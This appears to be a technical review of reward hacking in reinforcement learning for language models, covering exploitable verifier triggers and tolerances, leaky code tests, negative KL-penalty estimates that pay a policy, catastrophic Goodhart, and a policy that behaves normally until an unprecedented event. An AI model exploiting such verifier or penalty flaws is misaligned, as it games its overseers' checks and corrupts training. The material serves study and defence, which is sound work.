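Frequency matters because training can only reinforce what the model produces. In groups of four answers per question, a phrase found in 12.8% of answers appears in 42% of groups, while one found in 1% appears in 4%. A version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger did not harm it. Conditional advantage matters because rewarding a phrase also strengthens the habit it is part of. If that habit usually accompanies correct arithmetic, the model stays fairly accurate, but it soon earns full marks on everything, and the reward no longer favors better answers. Training replaces correct arithmetic with the habit when the habit usually accompanies wrong answers.

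Gupta and Joshi summarize this as damage following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product is lowest for the collapse in the table, but it does not rank the other cases correctly, since "let me verify" has a negative product and did the least harm. The original study treats the two factors separately, which fits better because a trigger associated with wrong answers is disastrous if training picks it up and harmless if it doesn't. Even then, frequency may not be the whole explanation. The words "reason step by" were part of the instructions in every question, and the model learned to produce them by repeatedly copying the instructions instead of answering.

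### Making a trigger unreliable

Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" triggered an undeserved reward in 80% of cases, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the ideal level. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was slightly delayed but otherwise close to ideal. The faults that had caused plateaus also did less damage as they became less reliable.

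*J* helps to explain why. Suppose every answer contains the trigger. If it always works, right and wrong answers both earn 1 point and *J* is 0. If it works 80% of the time, a wrong answer earns 0.8 on average and *J* is 0.2, and at 50% *J* is 0.5. The systematic error has partly turned back into a random one, and right answers again earn more than wrong ones on average. Conditional advantage can't explain the result at 50%, although Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to its being too low. The exact verifier determines conditional advantage, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works.

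Occasional use of the exact verifier had a similar effect. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus mostly into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every answer the same score, so the models learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier.

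### When near misses count as right

The tolerance is the only fault in these experiments that a careful designer might add on purpose. With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything between 71.7 and 87.6 when the right answer is 79.637. By about step 50, nearly all the models' wrong answers fell inside the accepted range. If all four answers to a question earn 1 point, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model gets no training signal to move from nearly right to exactly right. Training stalled but did not collapse, because learning to get close does not undo the ability to calculate.

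A tolerance ten times as wide, which accepts anything between 0 and 159.3 in the same example, lowered the final accuracy by only another 2 to 4 points. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the right value, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

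A 10% tolerance is far wider than rounding requires, but the instruction-trained Qwen model plateaued even at 0.01%, which accepts errors of up to 0.008 around 79.637. It collapsed at every wider tolerance tested. The suggested reason is that this model could already produce nearly correct answers. Better models may therefore need tighter tolerances than weak ones.

Some existing verifiers have tolerances this large. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics verifiers on answers that were off by one. Three rejected all of them. The fourth, a reference design that allows a relative error of 0.01%, rejected them all when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because a difference of 1 is then within the tolerance. Its average false positive rate of 16% does not show this threshold. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments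 for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes the same fault in a scientific computing verifier, which accepted two circuit outputs that were off by one unit.

An absolute tolerance has the opposite weakness and fails when the correct values are small. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found this weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write fast programs for graphics processors. At the numerical precision they used, the benchmark accepts differences of up to 0.01. In one problem, every correct output is about 0.0000025, so a program that returns only zeros passes. The same was true of 4 of the 60 problems they examined. Two programs written by the models passed this way, and the benchmark credited one with a 283-fold speed-up although it had filled in only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues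 were not training the models, so these programs arose without any pressure to exploit the flaw. They propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct output and checking known properties, such as whether a row of probabilities sums to one.

### Errors in real test suites

A tolerance applies the same rule to every question, but the faults in test suites for code vary more from one problem to the next. Developers typically run a generated program on a few inputs and check the results, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on untested inputs.

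Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training and registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained one set of models on rewards from these tests and another on rewards from an extended suite with about 105 tests per problem. Each set had five training runs of 400 steps, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and using the same 250 problems.

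Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the stricter suite. On 292 problems not used in training, all scored with extended tests, the models trained on the stricter suite were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Both sets of models had improved, so the small gap does not come from a general failure to learn.

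Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and judged about 48% to be wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others were artefacts, such as acceptable code that the extended tests wrongly rejected. But there was no sign that the models were learning to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded answers that were false positives did not grow. It did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models either, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of them. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. The problem with the largest persistent group of wrong programs had 55 of them, all different from one another.

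*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for the contrast with the keyword experiments. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. This kept the verifier's false positive rate constant while they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. When each question had its own, false positives fell from about 13% of rewarded answers before training to 2.5% after, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one, false positives made up 16.0% of rewarded answers after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

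This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every question. If the scorer accepts a wrong answer on one question and rejects it on the other 63, the rejections lower that answer's probability on every question. If it accepts the answer on all 64, there are no rejections to lower its probability. In a control version with separate parameters for each question, sharing the same wrong answer across questions made almost no difference. In the fully shared case, the ten runs behind the average ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the share of false positives increased in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

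The trigger words in the arithmetic experiments worked on every question, while a gap in a test suite usually lets through particular wrong programs for one problem. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains why earlier studies disagree, which fits the evidence well. Zhang's result is also limited to short problems and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't rule out that a stronger model would find a trick that works across many test suites. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters against deliberately degraded verifiers. Training against one that accepted answers too easily lowered the true reward in every repetition, and the model exploited another overly lenient verifier even more.

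### Testing the verifier before training

The training rewards give little warning, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns as much as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) establishes limits on what anyone can detect from the verifier's feedback alone. Developers can instead look for false positives before training. One method is *fuzzing*, long used in software testing, in which a program generates many odd or malformed inputs to find those that cause a failure.

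Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used a fuzzer to test verifiers with planted bugs. The fuzzer produced answers with known faults, such as two contradictory results, and each answer went to a buggy verifier and a stricter one. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the faulty tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 56% of the faulty programs. The stricter verifiers accepted none. Ray also tested the effect of adding the stricter checks one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%, a check for contradictions had no effect, and a tighter numeric tolerance reduced the rate to zero.

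The planted bugs were easy to find. A search through a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials. A simple learning program that chose among such templates reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers.

These rates do not estimate how often verifiers fail in practice, since Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them. The study also did not train a neural network. Math-verify, an existing open-source verifier, accepted ten of the 60 wrong answers that Ray replayed through it. All ten contained the right value without marking it as the final answer, which is a fault only under Ray's stricter rules. A low rate can also be misleading, since one existing checker accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls only because it could not read any of them.

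Stricter checking also produces more false negatives. Xin rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and found that math-verify, in its default configuration, rejected about 20% of them, mostly because of spaces and punctuation such as a final full stop. Stricter checking is still usually safer, because false negatives have mostly delayed training, while exploitable false positives have stopped or reversed it.

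Fuzzing can find triggers that a model would never produce, so it helps to also test the verifier on the model's own answers. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This check needs little compute, and it predicted well which problems would later give undeserved rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would have removed about half of the false positives. Li and colleagues recommend starting repairs with mistakes that the model already makes on many different questions. In their experiments, true accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors.

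## Estimating the KL penalty, and how a policy can be paid by it

The KL penalty should only deduct points, since the true divergence is never negative. But training programs subtract an estimate of the divergence, which can be negative, and subtracting a negative estimate adds points.

The total reward for an answer is

$$R = r - \beta \cdot \widehat{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where *r* is the score for the task and the hat marks an estimate. The usual estimate, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives token by token, looks only at the tokens that appear in the answer:

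$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}.$$

Each probability depends on the question and on the tokens before *yₜ*. A token's *log-ratio* is positive if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the probability is lower.

In the earlier example, the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time. The true divergence is 0.37, but the estimate from a single answer is 0.59 for a "yes" and −1.61 for a "no", so at β = 0.1 answering "no" adds 0.16 points. This is noise and not yet an exploit, because the policy answers "no" only one time in ten and the deductions for the other nine answers outweigh the bonus. If it answered "no" more often, the bonus would shrink, reaching zero at 50%. As long as the tokens are sampled from the policy's own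 probabilities, the average log-ratio cannot be negative.

### When the generator overrides the policy

That guarantee fails if the program that generates the text picks tokens by some other rule. If the tokens really come from a distribution μ, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

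Normally μ equals π, so the second term is zero and the first is the divergence that the designer wanted. When μ and π differ, the policy can lower the result by assigning less probability to tokens that the generator will pick anyway, even if the text stays the same.

Hugging Face maintains TRL, a widely used library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and warned its users about this problem in a guide. The July 2024 version, *Training FAQ*, is no longer current. It describes two ways the estimate can go negative, and a copy of the guide in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* adds a third.

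One is *top-k sampling*, in which the generator draws only from the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose *k* is 2 and the reference model gives two words 45% each. The policy can give each of them 5% and spread the other 90% over a thousand other words. The two words still rank first, so the generator still picks each half the time, but each pick has a log-ratio of log(0.05/0.45) = −2.2.

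Another is a forced minimum length. A language model ends an answer with a special end token, and a developer who wants longer answers can make the generator ignore that token until the answer is long enough. In the 2024 version of the guide, the policy then gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones, whereas in the forum version the end token gets the high probability and the others get low ones.

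The formula shows that the forum version is right. The estimate covers only tokens that appear in the answer, and none of those before the minimum length is an end token. To make their log-ratios negative, the policy must give these ordinary tokens less probability than the reference model does. Probabilities sum to one, so the probability they lose must go to the end token. Under the 2024 wording, a policy that cut the end token's probability from 1% to zero would slightly raise the probabilities of ordinary tokens and so incur a small penalty.

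Suppose the reference model gives the end token a probability of 1% and a certain next word 50%. The policy gives the end token 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the other tokens in their old proportions, so the word falls to about 0.5%. Its log-ratio is log(0.005/0.5) = −4.6, as is every other ordinary token's. Until the response reaches a minimum length, here 20 tokens, the generator discards the end token and rescales the rest, which restores the reference model's proportions. Over those 20 tokens, the log-ratios add up to −92. At β = 0.05, the default given in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation as of August 2026, the KL penalty adds 4.6 points to the policy's reward.

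That is a large bonus compared with typical reward model scores. Two sample answers in the same documentation scored 3.9 and 6.8. The bonus also has no upper limit, and raising the end token's probability to 99.99% would double it. Without the minimum length, this policy would end 99% of its answers before the first word.

The forum version adds a case about padding. Generators usually write several answers in parallel and fill those that end early with padding tokens until the longest is complete. If the program fails to leave these tokens out when it adds up the log-ratios, the policy can raise its score by giving them a very low probability, without making the answer worse, because the padding is not part of it. The fault would probably also favour short answers, since they contain the most padding.

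The guide recommended switching off the minimum length, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling (which limits the candidates by their total probability instead of their number), so that the generator draws from the policy's full distribution and μ equals π. It also recommended using the end token as padding and capping the number of new tokens (at 32 in the example). Hugging Face wrote that it usually saw no problems with these settings, and advised keeping the estimated divergence between 0 and 10.

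### The K1 and K3 estimators

Practitioners call the log-ratio estimate *K1*. John Schulman, a researcher then at OpenAI, popularized an alternative in 2020 that has become known as *K3*. With δ = π_ref(*y*)/π(*y*), the two are

$$K_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad K_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta.$$

Over the policy's own samples, δ averages Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. The added part, δ − 1, therefore averages zero, so K3, like K1, is *unbiased*, meaning its average is the true divergence. K3 also cannot be negative, because the line δ − 1 touches the curve log δ at δ = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. The yes-or-no example gives these values.

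| Answer | Policy | Reference model | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average over the policy's answers | | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

K3 would also have removed the bonus for the forced tokens. For those tokens δ is 100, so K3 is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4, and each one incurs a large deduction. That number doesn't correctly measure drift either. PyTorch's documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate* states that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution that the program scores. For other tokens it remains non-negative but no longer estimates a KL divergence.

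K3 does not always vary less from sample to sample than K1, although developers often prefer it for that reason and Hugging Face still repeats Schulman's remark that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". In the small example above, the variance is 0.45 for K3 and 0.43 for K1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that nothing guarantees K3 a lower variance. They measured how far the small model GPT-2 had moved after training to write positive film reviews, and found that the variance of K3 could grow without bound. When training has made a token very unlikely, the policy rarely samples it, but K3 is enormous when it does.

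A cruder way to keep the estimate from going negative is to replace every negative log-ratio with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) describes this fix in AlpacaFarm, an open-source training library. The fix makes the estimate too high. In the yes-or-no example, the average becomes 0.53 instead of 0.37.

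Amini and colleagues propose computing the divergence exactly at each position, over every token the policy could have produced next. Each term is then a true divergence and cannot be negative, the total stays unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of K1. In the minimum-length example, the penalty would deduct about 4.5 per token, before multiplying by β, instead of adding 4.6. Amini and colleagues report no computational overhead, but Sun and colleagues had avoided summing over the whole vocabulary because it takes too much memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) offers a compromise that computes the terms for the most probable tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a sample.

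### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

Training a policy requires the *gradient* of the penalty, which is the direction and strength of the push on each probability. A correct estimate of the penalty's size does not guarantee a correct gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that several open-source projects and papers had overlooked this.

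The policy affects the average of an estimate by changing both the value attached to each answer and how often each answer occurs. The full gradient is the sum of these two effects, but the program accounts for only one of them, depending on where it puts the penalty. If the penalty is in the *reward*, the program subtracts the estimate from the score as a fixed number, and training makes answers with large deductions rarer. If the penalty is in the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, the program differentiates the estimate itself and ignores the change in how often each answer occurs.

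In the yes-or-no example, let *p* be the probability of yes, now 0.9. The slope of the true divergence is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, which is how strongly the penalty should push *p* back towards 50%. Differentiating K1 gives 1/*p* = 1.11 for a yes and −1/(1 − *p*) = −10 for a no, so the average is 0.9 × 1.11 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. The reference model's probabilities don't appear in either derivative. K1 therefore adds only noise when it is used in the loss, but provides the full average push of 2.2 when it is used in the reward.

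For K3, the part in the loss is 4.4. Tang and Munos show that this is the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference model first instead of the policy. The part in the reward is 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2, which pushes *p* further from 50%. This happens because K3 makes its largest deduction, 2.39, when the answer is "no", which the policy already rarely gives, and the deduction makes that answer even rarer.

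Using k3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference model, but it balances that pull against the reward differently from the intended penalty. If yes earns one point and no earns nothing, then at β = 0.1 the intended penalty leads to a policy that answers yes 99.995% of the time, while the reversed penalty from k3 leads to about 95%.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) shows which versions are equivalent. It includes a third estimator, K2 = ½(log δ)², which is a biased estimate of the divergence. But the derivative of K2 is the log-ratio times the derivative of log π, so K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward, provided that the answers come from the current policy.

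They also show that K3 in the loss replaces the correct strength of the push, −log δ, with the approximation 1 − δ. The two nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference model. For a token that is a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the correct value is 4.6 but the approximation gives 0.99, so K3 barely restrains the policy. For a token that is a hundred times less likely, the correct value is −4.6 but the approximation gives −99, so the push is far too strong.

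A program can take the KL penalty's value and gradient from different formulas. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version that reports K3's value and uses K2's gradient. Even a gradient that is correct at each token can be incomplete. Tang and Munos note that a token-by-token loss ignores how an early token affects later divergences by influencing which tokens follow.

### Four configurations in training

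The most direct test of these differences is *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025, revised in 2026), which put K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with five answers per question and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. An exact verifier gave the task reward. The table shows their results next to the pushes from the yes-or-no example, where the correct value is 2.2.

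| Configuration | Push towards the reference model | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.2 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −2.2 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 4.4 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at one lower value, reported as 0.3 in the text and 0.1 in a caption. Where training remained stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero average. With four updates per batch of answers instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β.

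Both stable configurations worked, but K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher in the sciences. Raising β lowered performance in both configurations, so these results don't show that a stronger penalty helps.

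The penalty was more useful in *asynchronous* training, where answers come from a policy several updates old. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it, but the other two configurations did not.

Other set-ups gave less dramatic results. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics questions at β = 0.5, sampling every answer from the current policy. With K1 in the loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, and they saw no collapse. K2 and K3 in the loss both restrained the policy, but K2 kept it closer to the reference model and gave steadier rewards.

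Sun and colleagues had put K3 in the reward without a collapse. In their 2023 experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, judging models preferred the resulting answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 49.0% of comparisons, compared with 46.7% for K1 and 48.2% for no penalty. They used a β of only 0.02 and trained just 0.2% of the model's parameters, which probably kept the policy near the reference model. Close to the reference model, the two parts of K3's gradient almost cancel. At *p* = 0.6 in the yes-or-no example, K3 in the reward pushes with a strength of only −0.01, so it is almost no penalty.

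### Exploitation and failed optimization

Training can collapse after a change to the KL penalty even if the policy isn't exploiting the estimate. If a policy is exploiting the estimate, its total reward rises because the penalty has become a bonus, while its task score stalls or falls. In an optimization failure, the updates are too noisy or point the wrong way, and the change doesn't raise the policy's total reward.

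The collapses with K3 in the reward seem to come from errors in the gradient. K3 cannot be negative, so no policy could have earned a bonus from it, and *A Comedy of Estimators* attributes the collapses to the gradient's bias and variance. A further experiment supports this explanation. With K3 in both the reward and the loss, the two parts added up to the correct gradient. Qwen then trained stably for 150 steps at β = 0.1 and did better on the science tests than with any other configuration compared. The reward still included the K3 deduction, so that deduction alone cannot explain the collapses.

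K1 in the loss is harder to classify. Its gradient averages zero only if the current policy generated the tokens. With a forced minimum length, the average log-ratio contains the term log(1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability of the end token, so minimizing the loss directly raises *e*. That would produce the exploit without any reasoning by the model. Several updates on the same batch create a similar mismatch, because the later updates use tokens from an older policy. Minimizing K1 then lowers the probability of those tokens, which may explain why Qwen collapsed at every β with four updates per batch.

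*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports both symptoms in a run with a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With K1 in the loss, the estimated divergence plunged below zero and the gradients grew out of control. The falling estimate lowered the loss, but the paper's interpretation is that the policy was drifting without restraint. K3 caused sudden spikes in the gradient, while K2 remained smooth.

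With K1 in the reward, training would lead to the generation exploits less directly. A forced token with a low probability earns a bonus, and the update then makes that token more likely, which shrinks the bonus. But the bonus also reinforces earlier tokens, so training could favour openings after which the policy gives the end token a high probability and the generator forces the policy to continue. The 2024 guide asserts that exploiting such a bug is often much easier than learning the task, but it describes no run in which this happened, so the evidence for the generation exploits is mostly the arithmetic.

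A strongly negative estimate doesn't prove exploitation either. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a TRL user reported an estimate of −5,530, which at β = 0.05 would add 276 points to the reward. In the same log, the average ratio between the new and the previous policy's probabilities had reached about 2 × 10¹⁵, compared with the program's warning threshold of 10. Soon afterwards the numbers became undefined and the program could no longer generate text. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. This looks like numerical breakdown, although one of the user's attempted fixes was to set a minimum output length, which the guide had warned against.

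Developers can more easily tell task improvement from a bonus collected through a negative penalty if they track the task score and the penalty separately. TRL records both, but its current documentation calls the total the ultimate objective and says it should keep rising if training works. The total would also rise if the policy were collecting that bonus.

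## What a correctly computed KL penalty still permits

Developers can avoid errors in estimating the KL penalty, at least in principle. Suppose, then, that a training program computes the divergence exactly and finds the policy with the highest total reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this policy. With the penalty weight β written out, it gives an answer *y* the probability

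$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where *r*(*y*) is the score and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference model sets the starting odds and the score shifts them. At β = 0.1, one extra point makes an answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to its rivals. It makes no difference whether the point came from better work or from a mistake by the evaluator, because the divergence depends only on probabilities.

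The KL penalty depends more on how often the trained model produces a kind of output than on how rare that output was in the reference model. If its share of answers rises from *q* to a small value *p*, it adds about *p* log(*p*/*q*) to the divergence. The logarithm grows slowly, so an output that has become a billion times as likely adds only 0.02 nats if it appears once in a thousand answers.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

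*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and shows that whether this becomes a serious weakness depends on how often the reference model's outputs have extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Financial returns are a familiar example. A normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

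Suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², because of errors in the evaluator. It then exceeds one million once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points on average. The divergence is

$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log \frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

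(a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). Rarer and more extreme outputs give the same gain for even less.

| Reward threshold | Reference model's share above it | Policy's share above it | Minimum gain | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| One billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.000027 |
| One trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.000000034 |

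Raising β does not solve this. Even at β = 10,000, the policy in the first row loses only about 200 of its 1,000 points, and for any larger β, a high enough threshold makes the deduction negligible. The formula for the best policy also no longer applies, because *Z* is infinite and the total reward has no maximum.

The true value hardly changes, since the policy almost always does what the reference model would do. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the divergence approaches zero. For a normally distributed value with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of *d* can raise the average by at most √(2*d*). This limit is 0.2 for the first row of the table and 0.0003 for the last. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true value *catastrophic Goodhart*.

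With light-tailed rewards, a policy can no longer gain a lot of reward for little KL divergence by favoring rare outputs. If the reference model's reward exceeds *t* with probability e⁻ᵗ, a policy can gain 10 points by giving outputs above 1,000 a share of 1%, but this adds about 0.01 × (1,000 − 4.6) ≈ 10 nats of KL divergence. Giving outputs above 10,000 a share of 0.1% also adds about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also show that if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value rises without limit as β approaches zero, so a weak penalty is enough in that case.

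Kwa and colleagues found much the same dividing line, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an optimizer that uses no KL penalty and only picks outputs with a reward above some threshold.

Independence between the evaluator's errors and true value is a demanding assumption. In one counterexample, true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator makes errors only on outputs with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. An output can score 10 by having a true value of 10, which happens about once in 10²³ outputs, or by falling in that range and receiving an error of at least 9, which happens a few times in a million. Nearly all the highest scorers therefore fall in that range, so stricter selection cannot raise their true value above about 1, even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

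Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why true quality eventually fell in the 2022 experiments on overoptimizing reward models. They also allow that the cause may have been heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones they measured.

### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Those measurements covered two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Kwa and colleagues used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that the chat model Llama 7B wrote. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The chat model's texts are the more relevant test, since no developer would use a reference model that generates random tokens.

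Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that gave the best sequence they found as 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a better exploit. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

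Even with heavy tails, training might not find these policies. Training uses sampled answers, and it would take about a trillion samples from the reference model to get one output from the first row of the table. A whole run in the arithmetic experiments with planted errors sampled only 128,000 answers. A reward of one million would also stand out in any log. Training is therefore unlikely to find this exploit by chance, but a model that worked out how to produce the output would not have to rely on chance.

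Kwa and colleagues likewise think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for true value to rise. They are more worried about programs that adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target. Suppose an exploit already supplies 1,000 points of reward from one answer in a thousand. Making it a tenth rarer would lose 100 points, while giving up all improvement in the other answers might lose one or two. A policy with limited divergence would therefore score higher by giving up the quality of its ordinary answers and making the exploit more extreme.

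Limiting the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1, for example, can't give any output a million points, although a common trigger can still ruin training. But limits are a disadvantage when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its designer capped the reward.

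### Unfamiliar situations

The penalty also relies on the reference model being safe to imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case in which the reference model only predicts what trusted people would do. Language models trained on human text roughly fit this description.

A KL penalty that keeps a policy close to an accurate imitator of a trusted person can still permit actions the person would never take. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, and the policy matches the imitator exactly. The person's divergence from the imitator is only −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and the policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

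Such gaps are widest in situations the training data did not cover. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. One of these hypotheses is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and maximize the agent's reward from then on. Until the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, so no amount of data from before the event counts against it.

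If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must keep at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of its weight on such behaviour. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × log 2 ≈ 14 nats over its entire lifetime. At β = 0.05, the penalty is at most 0.7 points. A realistic description would be longer, but the limit on the penalty depends on the length of the description, not on how long the policy acts or how much harm it does.

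More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, some simple events that had never happened before do happen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This is a theorem about an ideal predictor that nobody can build. To test its practical relevance, the paper reports an experiment that trained a language model with Mixtral-8x7B, a strong open model at the time, as the reference. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained policy exploited this. The paper describes the result as bad but not catastrophic. It proposes using a reference model that asks for help when uncertain, but without a practical way to test the idea.

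They do not recommend replacing KL with just any other measure. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved. If the reference model would never take a disastrous action, moving 0.1% of the probability to that action gives a total variation distance of 0.001 but an infinite KL divergence.

### Making rare outputs more expensive

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that rises much faster for outputs the reference model considers unlikely. It uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

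$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself. For the policy that exceeds a million points once in a thousand answers, the ratio for those answers is a billion, and its natural logarithm is 20.7. Weighted by their frequency of 0.001, those answers add about 0.02 to the KL divergence and one million to the χ² divergence.

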